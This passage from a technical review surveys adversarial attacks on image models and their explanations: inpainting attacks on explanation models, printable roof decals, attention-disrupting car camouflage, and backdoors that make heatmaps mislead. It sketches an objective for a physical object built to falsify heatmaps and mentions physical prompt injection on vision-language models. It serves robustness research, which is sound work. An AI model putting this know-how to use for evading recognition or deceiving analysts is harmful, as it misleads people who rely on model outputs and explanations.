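Here $p$ is the classifier's probability, $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise at that step, and $s$ is the strength of the push, set to 0.3. Later denoising steps smooth over the traces of each push.

To make the result resemble a particular photograph, ScoreAdv blends that photograph in at each step, as in RePaint. The mask is an attribution map from Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights activation maps by their effect on the class score instead of by gradients. Pixels come mostly from the photograph where the map's values are high, and from the model where they are low. After generating the image, the attack adjusts the starting noise and runs again, three times in all.

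On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, ScoreAdv succeeded 97.6% of the time against ResNet-50. The same pictures succeeded 51.2% of the time on average against nine other networks, and 40.1% of the time against the transformer ViT-B.

ScoreAdv has no norm limit, but its pictures were closer to the originals than those from the standard norm-bounded attack in Huang and Tang's comparison. They report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.8 decibels for ScoreAdv, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.029 per value and an $l_2$ distance of about 11 on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. The norm-bounded attack had a ratio of 23.9 decibels, or a distance of about 25. A distance of 11 is still over 100 times the default radius that Anani and colleagues certify.

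ScoreAdv targets only predictions and has no term for the heatmap in its objective. Huang and Tang count an attack as successful whenever the classifier returns the wrong class, without asking people what they see in the picture, so a picture that had really turned into the target class would also count. This probably did not happen often, because the edited pictures stayed similar to the originals (0.83 on structural similarity), but no measurement in the study rules it out.

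### Removing an object that the explanation mentions

*Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used inpainting to attack written explanations. The systems it targeted take a photograph and a question, and return an answer with a one-sentence reason. *Black Box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and its Natural Language* (2023) earlier described an attack on the written explanations of a model that recognizes activities. That attack made unrestricted changes to the image and relied only on the model's final output.

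Yeh and colleagues used two datasets. VQA-X has 33,000 question–answer pairs about 28,000 photographs, each with a human-written explanation. A-OKVQA has 25,000 questions with answers and reasons. Both take their photographs from MS-COCO, which includes boxes drawn around 80 kinds of objects. The model under attack was DistilGPT2, a small language model that receives image features from CLIP. The abstract mentions two widely used models, but the description of the experiments covers only this architecture.

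The attack chooses an object by a fixed rule. Let $S_I$ be the kinds of object in the photograph, $S_{QA}$ those named in the question or the answer, and $S_E$ those named in the explanation. The candidates for removal are

$$S_{\text{candidate}}=S_E\cap(S_I\setminus S_{QA})$$

that is, objects that appear in the photograph and the explanation but not in the question or answer. If the question is "Is this an old photo?", the answer is "no" and the explanation mentions a man's modern clothes, the man is a candidate. The attack takes the most frequent candidate, and a diffusion model paints it out.

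For comparison, Yeh and colleagues ran two existing attacks, dispersion reduction (DR) and self-supervised perturbation (SSP). Both disturb the features a network computes from an image but leave the objects in place. A language model then scored the explanations for correctness, detail and context (higher is better). The table gives the correctness scores for all explanations and for those that came with a right answer.

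| Dataset | Attack | Correctness, all | Correctness, right answers only | Answer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | DR | 2.79 | 3.03 | 74.1 |
| | SSP | 2.72 | 2.98 | 72.6 |
| | object removal | 2.20 | 2.39 | 70.1 |
| A-OKVQA | DR | 2.22 | 3.09 | 36.8 |
| | SSP | 2.26 | 3.00 | 38.7 |
| | object removal | 1.93 | 2.72 | 33.3 |

Object removal gave the lowest scores everywhere, including for detail and context. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the model relies on superficial correlations instead of understanding the scene.

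The tables contain no scores for unedited photographs, so they show how the attacks compare but not how much any of them lowered the scores. DR and SSP might have had almost no effect. The accuracy gap between SSP and object removal is also only 2.5 percentage points, and with 1,400 validation questions in VQA-X, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If only some of the photographs contained a removable object, the standard error is larger.

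Yeh and colleagues describe the edits as minimal and localized because the edited photographs had an average CLIP similarity to the originals of 81.7% on VQA-X and 82.1% on A-OKVQA. CLIP similarity is the cosine similarity between two vectors, each representing a whole photograph, so it can't show where a photograph was changed. They also don't report the similarity of two unrelated photographs, or of a photograph before and after DR or SSP, so the 82% has no baseline.

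The attack also does not search for the worst case, since it picks one object by rule without checking how the model responds. An attacker who tried every removable object with several fillings each could only do better, so the results do not measure how badly inpainting could mislead this model. But the attack needs no access to the model, so anyone with an image editor could carry it out.

### Why a lower score is partly built in

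The rule always removes something the explanation mentioned, so the old explanation can become false. A model that describes the new photograph correctly will then differ from the old explanation, but the scores are higher for explanations that agree with the old one.

Yeh and colleagues also measured word overlap, which shows the problem clearly. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order. Suppose the old explanation is "the man is wearing modern clothing" and the man has been removed from the image. A model that repeats the sentence scores 100%, although the sentence is now wrong. A model that writes "the photo is in bright colour" scores 33%, because it shares only "the" and "is" with the old explanation. On VQA-X, ROUGE-L was 43.0 after object removal, compared with 47.0 for DR and 47.1 for SSP. The lower score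 could come from worse explanations or from explanations that correctly describe the edited image.

On VQA-X, the gap in correctness was slightly larger among right answers (0.59 to 0.64 points) than among all answers (0.52 to 0.59). So wrong answers did not cause the gap, but the missing object still could have.

Inpainting may also change the correct answer. The rule protects objects named in the question or answer, but "yes" and "no" don't name any. One VQA-X question asks whether a photograph was taken at an event, and the reference answer is "yes", because people have gathered in costume. Under the rule, the people could be removed, and "yes" may then no longer be right. In a separate test, Yeh and colleagues reworded this question without changing the photograph. The model then answered "no", because there were no people in the picture, and they rightly counted this as a contradiction.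 If they had painted out the people instead, the same response would have been correct, but the scores would still have counted it as a failure.

### What the judge was shown

A judge given the edited photograph could detect that the man was gone. Yeh and colleagues took their scoring method from *Video-ChatGPT* (Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues, 2023), which developed it for a chatbot that answers questions about videos. In the original method, GPT-3.5 rates each answer.

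Two later papers, *∞-Video* (2025) and *Score2Instruct* (2025), reprint prompts from this family. GPT-3.5 receives the question, the correct answer and the predicted answer as text. The prompt requires the predicted answer to match the content of the video, but GPT-3.5 does not receive the video. The instructions published with the benchmark, MBZUAI Oryx's *Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Video-based Conversational Models*, describe the same process. The user first generates answers from the videos, then runs the correctness script on the file of answers.

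Yeh and colleagues do not publish their prompt. If they used the method unchanged, their judge was not given a photograph, edited or not, and could only compare the model's sentence with the old reference. It would then have had the same problem as ROUGE-L, except that it would accept synonyms.

The scores also depend on the judge. When Maaz and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with the open model Vicuna as the judge, their chatbot's consistency score rose from 2.37 to 3.09, although it kept its lead over the other chatbots. A score of 2.20 therefore means little except in comparison with other scores from the same judge. They also report a blind test of whether people could tell two kinds of training data apart, but it did not check whether GPT-3.5's scores agreed with human ratings.

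### A pond and an old photo

Yeh and colleagues show two edited photographs, and both reveal more than the averages do.

In the first, the question is "Is this the ocean?" The reference answer is "no", because this is a small pond with the other shore close by. Yeh and colleagues report that the model also answered "no" at first, and its explanation was the dog in the water. When they painted out the dog, the model's answer changed to "yes", with the explanation "There are large, green trees and a lake."

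The photograph still shows a pond, so "no" is still right and the reference explanation is still true. The new answer is wrong whichever reference one uses. The new explanation seems to fit the photograph better than the new answer does, since a lake isn't an ocean, and a judge who read only the explanation might approve of it.

The printed reference explanation doesn't mention a dog, so the published rule would not have selected the dog. It may have come from another reference explanation or from the model's own sentence. The example also doesn't show why the answer changed. Yeh and colleagues believe the model treated the dog as evidence against the ocean, but the new water in the dog's place may instead have looked like the sea. They could distinguish these two causes by filling the same region in many different ways. If the answer changed every time, that would point to the missing dog.

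In the second photograph, the question is "Is this an old photo?" The reference answer is "no", because the colours are vibrant and the man wears modern clothes. After DR and SSP, the model still answered "no" and mentioned the man's modern clothing. With the people painted out, the model answered "no" and explained, "It is in black and white."

Here the part of the reference explanation about the man no longer applies, but the part about the colours does. The model's sentence is wrong by either standard, because the photograph is in colour. Black and white wouldn't be a good reason for "no" either, since it usually suggests an older photograph. This is the clearest failure in the study, and only someone who can see the edited photograph can establish it.

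Each example shows that inpainting can produce a serious inconsistency. How often this happens is unknown, because the averages combine these cases with explanations that changed for good reason.

### When the explanation should change

Definitions of explanation robustness that compare $h(x)$ with $h(x')$ assume that the right explanation is the same for both inputs. This assumption is usually harmless when the change is faint noise, but whether it holds for inpainting depends on the edit.

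| Edit | True answer | Right explanation | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint out a background object that plays no part in the answer | same | same | the explanation changes |
| Paint out the man in "Is this an old photo?" | same | drops the man, keeps the colours | the explanation still mentions the man |
| Paint out the people in "Is this at an event?" | may change | changes with the answer | the answer and explanation stay as they were |

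A stable explanation is therefore correct in some cases and wrong in others. Let $r(x)$ be the right explanation for picture $x$. Suppose the model's explanation of the original was exactly right, and a defence guarantees that it moves by at most $\tau$. If the right explanation moves by $d$, the triangle inequality gives

$$D\big(h(x'),\,r(x')\big)\ge d-\tau$$

If heatmap scores are non-negative and sum to one, we can measure the distance between two heatmaps in $l_1$. When an edit removes an object that holds 60% of the heat, the right map loses 0.6 there and gains 0.6 elsewhere, so it moves by 1.2. A defence that limits the map's change to $\tau = 0.2$ then keeps the map at least 1.0 away from the right one. A stronger defence, with a smaller $\tau$, makes this error larger.

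For a written explanation, a person can often work out $r(x')$ by looking at the edited picture. The right heatmap is harder to work out, because it should show what the model used, which nobody can see in a photograph. It can also change outside the edited region. In the earlier example of a "soccer ball" score that multiplies a patch pattern by the grass, painting out the pattern makes the whole score zero, so the grass correctly loses all its heat even though none of its pixels have changed.

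The first row of the table has a related difficulty. A person may think the dog is irrelevant to whether the water is an ocean, but if the model relied on the dog, a faithful explanation has to change once the dog is removed. The change then correctly exposes a fault in the model's reasoning. Yeh and colleagues' scores cannot distinguish a model that relies on the wrong features from one whose explanations misrepresent what it relies on.

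### Explanations that fail to change

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied the same problem for class labels in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, where excessive invariance means a model's tendency to ignore changes that matter. They compare the model with an oracle, in practice a group of people, who supply the true label. An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's output while the true label stays the same. They use the term invariance-based adversarial example for the reverse case, in which the true label changes but the model's output does not.

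Robustness to attacks can conflict with sensitivity to real changes in a picture. For example, a model that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust in the usual sense, because no attack can change its output, but it misses every real change.

To test less extreme models, Jacobsen and colleagues altered handwritten digits from MNIST. For each digit, the attack searched the training pictures of other digits for the closest match, after some rotating, shifting or resizing. It then copied over only the strokes that seemed necessary to change the digit, turning an 8 into a 3, for example, which altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. A second version of the attack could change every pixel, but by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people labelled the pictures. The first version changed the digit that people saw in 55% of cases, and the second in 21%.

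Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that models trained to resist norm-bounded attacks are more vulnerable to such edits than undefended ones. Their results only partly support this. On the successful edits of a few pixels, an undefended network agreed with people 54% of the time. A network designed to resist sparse changes agreed 38% of the time, but another robust model, ABS, agreed 58% of the time. On the successful edits of the second kind, the undefended network and all but one of the robust models agreed with people 0% of the time, and the remaining model agreed 5% of the time. The models wrongly kept the old digit, but robustness training can't explain this error, because the undefended network made it too.

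They also give an example with an ImageNet photograph labelled "tennis ball". One altered version has almost invisible noise, at an $l_2$ distance of 24.3. The other removes the tennis ball and leaves a strawberry, at a distance of only 23.2. Any norm ball large enough to include the noise also includes the edit. If a defence kept the heatmap fixed throughout that ball, the heatmap would still highlight where the tennis ball used to be. The certificates of Anani and colleagues avoid this conflict because their radius is about 230 times smaller, but for the same reason they do not cover the edit.

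An explanation is excessively invariant if it stays the same when the reason for the prediction has gone. For example, a model's explanation may still mention the man's clothes after inpainting has removed him from the image. That model looks robust if its explanation is compared with the old reference.

### Similar edits used as explanations

Some researchers make edits like these to explain a classifier. The edited picture, called a counterfactual explanation, looks realistic but gets a different label, so its differences from the original show what the classifier responds to. For example, a photograph of an Egyptian cat, edited so that the classifier calls it a Persian cat, might show longer, fluffier fur.

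Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks both try to flip a label with a small change. Ordinary attacks make poor explanations because the change looks like noise. Their method, ACE, runs an attack with no norm limit, but adds a little noise to the picture and removes it with a diffusion model before passing the picture to the classifier. This filters out fine noise, so the attack has to make visible changes, such as turning a neutral face into a smiling one. ACE then marks where the picture has changed most and uses RePaint to bring everything else back to the original. It flipped the label in at least 95% of cases.

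Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, argue that many counterfactual explanations change too much at once. In their example, an earlier method turns a jay into a bulbul, another bird, by altering its head, its feathers, the branch and even the copyright caption. Nobody can tell which of these changes mattered. They therefore fix a region $R$ in advance and look for a realistic picture $x'$ that meets two conditions:

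$$\arg\max_{c} f_c(x')=y \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-R)\odot x'=(1-R)\odot x$$

The classifier must return the target class $y$, and nothing outside the region may change, as in the patch experiments of Subramanya and colleagues.

An attacker who uses inpainting to force a particular label must meet the same conditions. The attack differs from the explanation in what people see in the result. One test by Sobieski and colleagues replaces a zebra so that the classifier returns "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse. If the result is a picture of a sorrel, the new label is correct, and the picture shows what the classifier bases it on. If people still see a zebra, the picture is an adversarial example. Automatic measures of realism cannot distinguish these cases, because a realistic zebra and a realistic sorrel can both score well.

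Painting the dog out of the pond photograph gave a rough counterfactual explanation. It showed that something in that part of the picture affected the answer, which was not evident from the model's own sentence about trees and a lake. But a single filling can't show which feature in the region matters. The diffusion model also bases part of the new content on what usually belongs there, and the classifier may not have responded to that part at all.

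The explanation also depends on how the region is chosen. Sobieski and colleagues' method lets the user draw the region or computes it from an attribution map. To compute it, the method divides the picture into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, sums the absolute integrated gradients in each, and keeps the highest-scoring cells until they cover 5% of the picture. Luu and colleagues also take the region from a heatmap, made with a method from the Grad-CAM family. If an attacker has hidden a patch from the heatmap, the region will probably exclude the patch. The method may still find an edit elsewhere that flips the label, and the user will then get a realistic explanation that leaves the patch unchanged.

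## Physical adversarial objects

The patches and inpainted scenes described so far existed only as image files, so the attacker could set the final pixels directly. Someone who paints a car or puts a sticker on a road sign controls only the design, and the printer, the light and the camera affect which pixels the model receives. A physical adversarial object is an item that still misleads the model despite these effects. Many such objects cause wrong predictions, and a few studies also examine the heatmap.

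### From a design to a heatmap

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed a decal for a vehicle's roof, meant to stop a model from recognizing the vehicle from above. They ran most of their tests in a simulated city.

The design is a square of 256 by 256 coloured dots. Other attackers change an object's shape or search over something more abstract than colours. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) train a generator to add realistic cracks, rust and peeling paint to traffic signs, then search for the kind of damage that makes a classifier misread the sign.

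Printing changes a pattern's colours. When Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the median difference between the requested and scanned colours was 14.4 units, on a scale where people barely notice a difference of 1. The printed colours were also 46% less vivid on average. The type of paper matters too, because a smooth surface can preserve more of the pattern, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023).

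The attacker then has to place the decal, which is 2 metres wide and must fit on one flat panel. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) notes that most tests of patches assume a fixed position. It instead pastes ten known patches at every second pixel position of 50,000 photographs.

Viewpoint made a large difference in the simulation. Against SegFormer-B0, a network that labels every pixel of a picture, the decal hid the vehicle in 69% of views from almost directly above at altitudes of 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4% at 50 to 63 metres. It never worked from more than 60 degrees off the vertical. Lighting mattered less, with success rates of 17% in the morning and 11% in the evening.

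The camera removes detail from the decal. At an altitude where each pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, the decal is about 36 pixels wide, so each pixel covers about seven dots in each direction and blends their colours. Software often shrinks the picture before the model receives it. If it reduced a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels to 224 by 224, the decal would measure about 6 by 11 pixels.

The model computes its scores, and the explanation method its heatmap, from the resized image. In a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The shrunken decal would be smaller than one cell, so the heatmap could not separate it from the rest of the roof.

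### One design, many pictures

A norm on the final pixels describes this attacker's choices poorly. Suppose the decal changes every value it covers by 0.5. At 5.6 cm per pixel, the $l_2$ distance between the pictures with and without the decal is about 31. At 2.8 cm per pixel, the decal covers four times as many pixels and the distance is about 62, although the attacker has made the same choice. There is also often no original picture to compare with. When a car drives past a camera, many pixels change from frame to frame even without an attack.

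A norm ball also lets the attacker change each picture differently, which a physical attacker cannot do. Shrestha and colleagues measured the effect of this freedom for 24 simulated views by comparing patches made for one view each with a single patch made for all vehicles and views. Both kinds of patch could use any colours. The separate patches made SegFormer-B0 lose 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch, while the shared patch made it lose 6.5%. Subramanya and colleagues made most of their hidden digital patches for a single picture each, so those patches had the same advantage.

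The 2023 survey's definition of a physical adversarial example therefore requires the result to look natural enough, "perceptible but not conspicuous", rather than to have a small norm. This criterion is closer to what an attacker needs but much harder to compute.

A norm can still limit changes to the design itself. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes patches, rendered in the driving simulator CARLA, that differ from an ordinary piece of city art by at most 2, 4 or 8 brightness levels. A certificate for the model's input, however, covers differences between photographs rather than between designs.

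### Optimizing over random views

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes the limits of the first physical attacks. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin's group printed adversarial pictures, photographed them almost head-on with a phone, and found that they still fooled a classifier. But such pictures often stopped working when the angle or lighting changed.

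Athalye and colleagues solved this by including the changes in the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for a texture $x'$ that works on average over random views:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_{adv}\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

Here $t$ is a random way of turning the texture into a picture, drawn from the distribution $T$, and $y_{adv}$ is the class the attacker wants. The second term keeps the object looking like the original by penalising distance in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match what people perceive. At each step, the method renders a batch of 40 views, averages their gradients and adjusts the texture. For a fixed view, each pixel of the rendering is a linear function of the texture, so the gradient is easy to compute.

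For objects to be printed, the random views included any rotation, light from half to twice the normal strength, camera noise, and errors of up to 30% in each colour channel. The method was used to make a 3D-printed turtle meant to be classified as a rifle, and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso. Of 100 photographs of the turtle, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, 16 as something else and 2 as a turtle. Of 100 photographs of the baseball, it labelled 59 as an espresso, 31 as something else and 10 as a baseball. The method guarantees nothing for views outside the chosen distribution.

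Two other early attacks used flat objects. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a printable patch that works in many scenes, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance. They describe it as extremely salient to the network, which fits the later finding that heatmaps highlight ordinary patches. Kevin Eykholt's group put black and white stickers on road signs, including a stop sign, and optimized them using photographs of the sign instead of rendered views. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) cites high success rates for that attack in laboratory and field tests.

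### Printability and smoothness

A design can also contain colours that no printer can reproduce. Attackers therefore add a penalty, which Shrestha and colleagues write as

$$\mathcal{L}_{gamut}=\frac{1}{\Delta_{ref}}\;\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\min_k \Delta E\big(\delta(u),c_k\big)-\Delta_{ref}\Big)\Big]$$

For each dot $u$ of the design $\delta$, the formula finds the nearest printable colour $c_k$ and computes the perceived difference $\Delta E$ between the two. Differences within the tolerance $\Delta_{ref}$ carry no penalty. Earlier attacks usually used a fixed list of printable colours, whereas Shrestha and colleagues measured the colours their own printer could produce.

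Real printer colours can strengthen or weaken an attack. Shrestha and colleagues compared their measured printer colours with an evenly spaced set, over three runs each. The measured colours made the attack stronger on three of six ordinary segmentation networks, raising success against one of them from 66% to 78%. On CLIPSeg, which finds objects from a text description, they reduced success from 55% to 43%. With a smaller decal on SegFormer-B0, applying all the realism limits together cut the success rate from 4.2% to 0.1%.

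A smoothness term penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. With $v_{r,c}$ for the value in row $r$ and column $c$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\sum_{r,c}\Big[(v_{r,c+1}-v_{r,c})^2+(v_{r+1,c}-v_{r,c})^2\Big]$$

The smoothness penalty is 3 for a row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, but only 1/3 for a gradual row of 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1. Smooth designs lose less when the camera blends neighbouring dots, and they look less like static.

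### Camouflage designed through attention maps

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, include the heatmap in the objective of a physical attack. They call it an attention map and compute it much as Grad-CAM does. Their attack, DAS, paints parts of a car to break up the map for the label "car". They reason that different networks' maps highlight similar parts of a car, so paint that disturbs one network's map should also fool others.

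The attack first finds the connected hot regions in the map. With $K$ regions, $G_k$ for the total heat in region $k$, $N_k$ for its number of pixels and $N$ for the pixels in the whole map, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_d=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{G_k}{N-N_k}$$

On a 7 by 7 map, a single region of ten cells with a heat of 0.8 each gives a loss of 8/39, or 0.21. Splitting it into two regions of five cells lowers the loss to 0.09, though the total heat is the same. Because the formula averages over regions, adding one separate hot cell in the background also lowers the loss, to 0.11, even though the car is as hot as before. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the heat has left the car.

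The objective also includes the smoothness term and a term that keeps the paint close to a chosen picture, such as a smiling face, so that people take it for decoration. The latter penalises a change along the picture's outlines 81 times as heavily as the same change elsewhere. No term in the objective directly rewards a wrong label.

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained the DAS camouflage on 12,500 pictures from CARLA, using attention maps from a ResNet-50, and tested it on 3,000 others with four different classifiers. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 32.5% on ResNet-152 and from 71.9% to 55.4% on DenseNet. For the physical test, they printed the camouflage, stuck it on a toy car and took 144 photographs with a phone. The classifiers recognized the plain toy in only 40% to 58% of photographs and the camouflaged one in 28% to 34%. ResNet-152 failed to recognize the car in only two more photographs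 with DAS than with an older camouflage called CAMOU.

Some of the drop in accuracy comes from having any paint on the car. Without the heatmap term, the attack only had to preserve the chosen picture and keep the surface smooth, yet accuracy on ResNet-152 still fell to 47.9% in simulation. On VGG-19 and DenseNet, paint made this way raised accuracy. Adding the heatmap term back lowered accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points on all four networks, which is better evidence that the term works than the total drop.

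The evidence about the heatmaps is more limited. In the study's example maps, the heat spreads out after the attack, but the main results include no measurement of how much heat moved off the car. The only numerical comparison of attention maps uses a photograph of a panda, and it measures how similar different networks' maps are without an attack.

The attack also acts on the map for the true label. In one example, the classifier called the toy car a sandal. A developer who wanted to know why would probably look at the map for "sandal", which DAS does not control.

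### Camouflage over the whole car

*FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) attacks object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. Its full-coverage camouflage leaves only the car's glass, tyres and lights bare, so part of the pattern is visible from every side. DAS had covered only the roof, bonnet and doors.

FCA attacks the detector YOLO-V3 directly, without using a heatmap in its objective. It lowers the overlap between the predicted box and the car, the confidence that the box contains an object, and the probability of "car". The loss also includes a smoothness term. During training, a renderer wraps the texture around a 3D model of the car, and a mask pastes the result into a CARLA scene in place of the original car.

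Both studies tested the same four detectors, and neither used any of them to design its camouflage. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which each detector found the car with a sufficiently accurate box, before and after the attack. Both studies used the same pictures for the simulated tests, but each group photographed its own toy car.

| Detector | DAS, simulated | DAS, toy car | FCA, simulated | FCA, toy car |
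|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-V5 | 92.1 → 72.6 | 100 → 92.4 | 92.1 → 32.1 | 100 → 65.3 |
| SSD | 81.5 → 65.8 | 90.3 → 56.3 | 81.5 → 28.7 | 78.5 → 29.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 86.0 → 62.1 | 68.1 → 44.4 | 86.0 → 34.0 | 88.9 → 24.3 |
| Mask R-CNN | 89.2 → 70.2 | 93.8 → 54.9 | 89.2 → 30.8 | 96.5 → 29.2 |

FCA's larger effect is only partly due to its larger painted area. Wang, Jiang and colleagues also extended DAS to the whole car, and YOLO-V5 then detected the car in 60.5% of the simulated pictures, compared with 32.1% for FCA. Disturbing a heatmap fooled these detectors less effectively than attacking a detector's output.

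A later study repeated the original DAS attack on its own toy car, and the results show how much physical attacks depend on the setup. In the first study, DAS lowered the detection rate of YOLO-V5 by 7.6 points and that of Mask R-CNN by 38.9. In the repeat, the drops were 0 and 28.5 points, respectively.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues inspected Grad-CAM maps after the attack and saw that the heat for the car had spread over the picture. They conclude that the evidence for the model's decision has changed. But the maps came from a ResNet-50 classifier, which was not one of the attacked detectors, and they appear only as example pictures. The maps show that the paint also disturbs another network, but they don't explain why YOLO-V5 missed the car.

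### Three roles for the heatmap

A changed heatmap can be a side effect of a physical attack, a means to fool the prediction, or the goal.

| Role of the heatmap | Examples | Test with a printed object |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect: the attack targets only the prediction | FCA, the roof decal | yes |
| Means: the attack uses the heatmap to change the prediction | DAS | yes |
| Goal: the attack is built to make the explanation false | hidden patches, X-Shift | none found |

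As a side effect, a physical adversarial object can either attract a model's attention in an explanation heatmap or receive little of it. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) reports printed patches that fooled a ResNet-18, along with heatmaps in which the patches drew the network's attention. In the simulated frames that Shrestha and colleagues examined, by contrast, only 0% to 6% of the Grad-CAM heat for "vehicle" fell on the roof decal.

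These shares are slightly below the 6.8% that Subramanya and colleagues reached with their hidden patches on VGG19-BN, but the two results mean different things. Subramanya and colleagues computed the heatmap for the label that the patch had produced, so it should have marked the patch. The decal lowers the score for "vehicle", and Grad-CAM discards negative values, so a faithful heatmap for "vehicle" should leave the decal dark even if nobody tried to hide it.

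The same difficulty affects DAS. If the paint stops the network from using the doors and roof to recognize the car, then a "distracted" heatmap that shows little heat there is accurate.

Attackers can also use a heatmap as a guide. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) uses Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50 to decide where to place a patch meant to fool another network. The attack does not try to control the heatmap that a user would see afterwards.

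It remains uncertain whether the roof decal's effect on even the prediction carries over from simulation to real objects. Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on two die-cast vehicles and photographed them at scaled-down distances. The detector RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 photographs that matched the simulated altitudes. With so few photographs, the decal's true success rate could still be as high as 13%. In simulation, the decal had succeeded against RetinaNet only 5% of the time, and at that rate 21 failures in a row would happen about a third of the time. The test therefore can't show whether the decal was less effective when printed.

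### Objects built to falsify an explanation

Four searches of arXiv, a research preprint server, found no study that photographed an object built to falsify the explanation of an unaltered model. The searches included work from 2025 and 2026 and work on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or match pictures with text. They did not cover the wider web, so such a study may exist elsewhere.

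Recent physical attacks on vision-language models target the output. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) use lighting to disrupt recognition in both digital and physical tests (*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*). Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) write instructions on objects in view of the camera (*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*). They tested ten models on question answering, planning and navigation in simulated and real settings, with success rates of up to 98%. Babadi and Karimipour's X-Shift attack does target the heatmap of such a model, but they tested it only on edited dataset images.

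The closest work to the missing test is on backdoors, in which the attacker tampers with the model beforehand. *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019) adds a component to a network. The component stays inactive until a sticker appears in the picture, then makes the Grad-CAM map highlight the sticker. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020) trains a network to move its saliency map to the edge of the picture when a certain pattern is present. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), the trigger can also change the prediction, while the false explanation draws the analyst's attention elsewhere. A sticker could trigger such an attack, but the attack relies on the altered model to produce the false map.

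For an unaltered model, the attack is easy to write down by combining the methods above. With $z$ for the design, $f$ for the model, $\ell$ for a classification loss, $h$ for the heatmap and $D$ for a distance between heatmaps, the attacker would solve

$$\min_z\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\ell\big(f(t(z)),\,y\big)+\lambda\,D\big(h(t(z)),\,h^*_t\big)\Big]$$

and add the printability and smoothness terms. The label $y$ is the original one if the attack should preserve the prediction. The false map $h^*_t$ needs its own version for every view. If the attacker wants the heat to fall on a wall behind the car, the wall moves through the picture as the camera moves, and from some angles it disappears.

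Keeping the heat off a sticker would be simpler. The renderer already knows which pixels the sticker covers in each view, so the attacker could reuse the penalty that Subramanya and colleagues applied to their digital patches. Their universal patches held only 0.9% of the heat on average, which shows that one design can draw little heat in many different pictures. But distance, angle and light never varied for those digital patches. As they vary, a printed sticker would have to both fool the model and draw little heat in the same photograph. The roof decal shows how much effectiveness an attack can lose when one design has to work in every view.

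## Whether existing defences carry over

To protect heatmaps from patches, repainted scenes or stickers, a developer can try existing defences that change how the network is trained, mask or clean the picture before the network classifies it, or combine several explanations. Researchers have mostly tested these defences by checking whether the prediction survives an attack. Such tests are relevant to dual attacks, which have to change the prediction, but they give no direct evidence about attacks that change only the heatmap.

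### From small changes to other attacks

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019) introduces a benchmark of attacks that defenders may not use in training. Each attack applies a visual effect, such as snow or warping, and searches for the settings that most degrade the classifier's performance. A norm limits the settings but not the resulting change to the picture. The main score is the average accuracy over eight attacks on ImageNet, at strengths that should leave the content recognizable to people.

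The table gives the percentage of pictures each network classified correctly. The first three networks are ResNet-50s trained in different ways. The last is ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer and larger network trained without adversarial examples.

| Test | Ordinary | l_infinity training, 8/255 | l_2 training, 5 | ConvNeXt-V2-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 87.3 |
| l_infinity attack, 4/255 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 0.0 |
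| Average of the eight attacks | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 19.2 |
| Changes made in JPEG's compressed format | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 0.0 |
| Warping | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 39.1 |
| Snowflakes | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 4.0 |
| Coloured polygons laid over the picture | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Patterned (Gabor) noise laid over the picture | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 23.1 |

Norm-bounded training helped against other attacks, but unevenly. Accuracy against the JPEG attack alone accounts for more than a third of the $l_2$ network's average. Accuracy stayed below 3% against polygons and patterned noise, which cover parts of the picture much as a sticker would.

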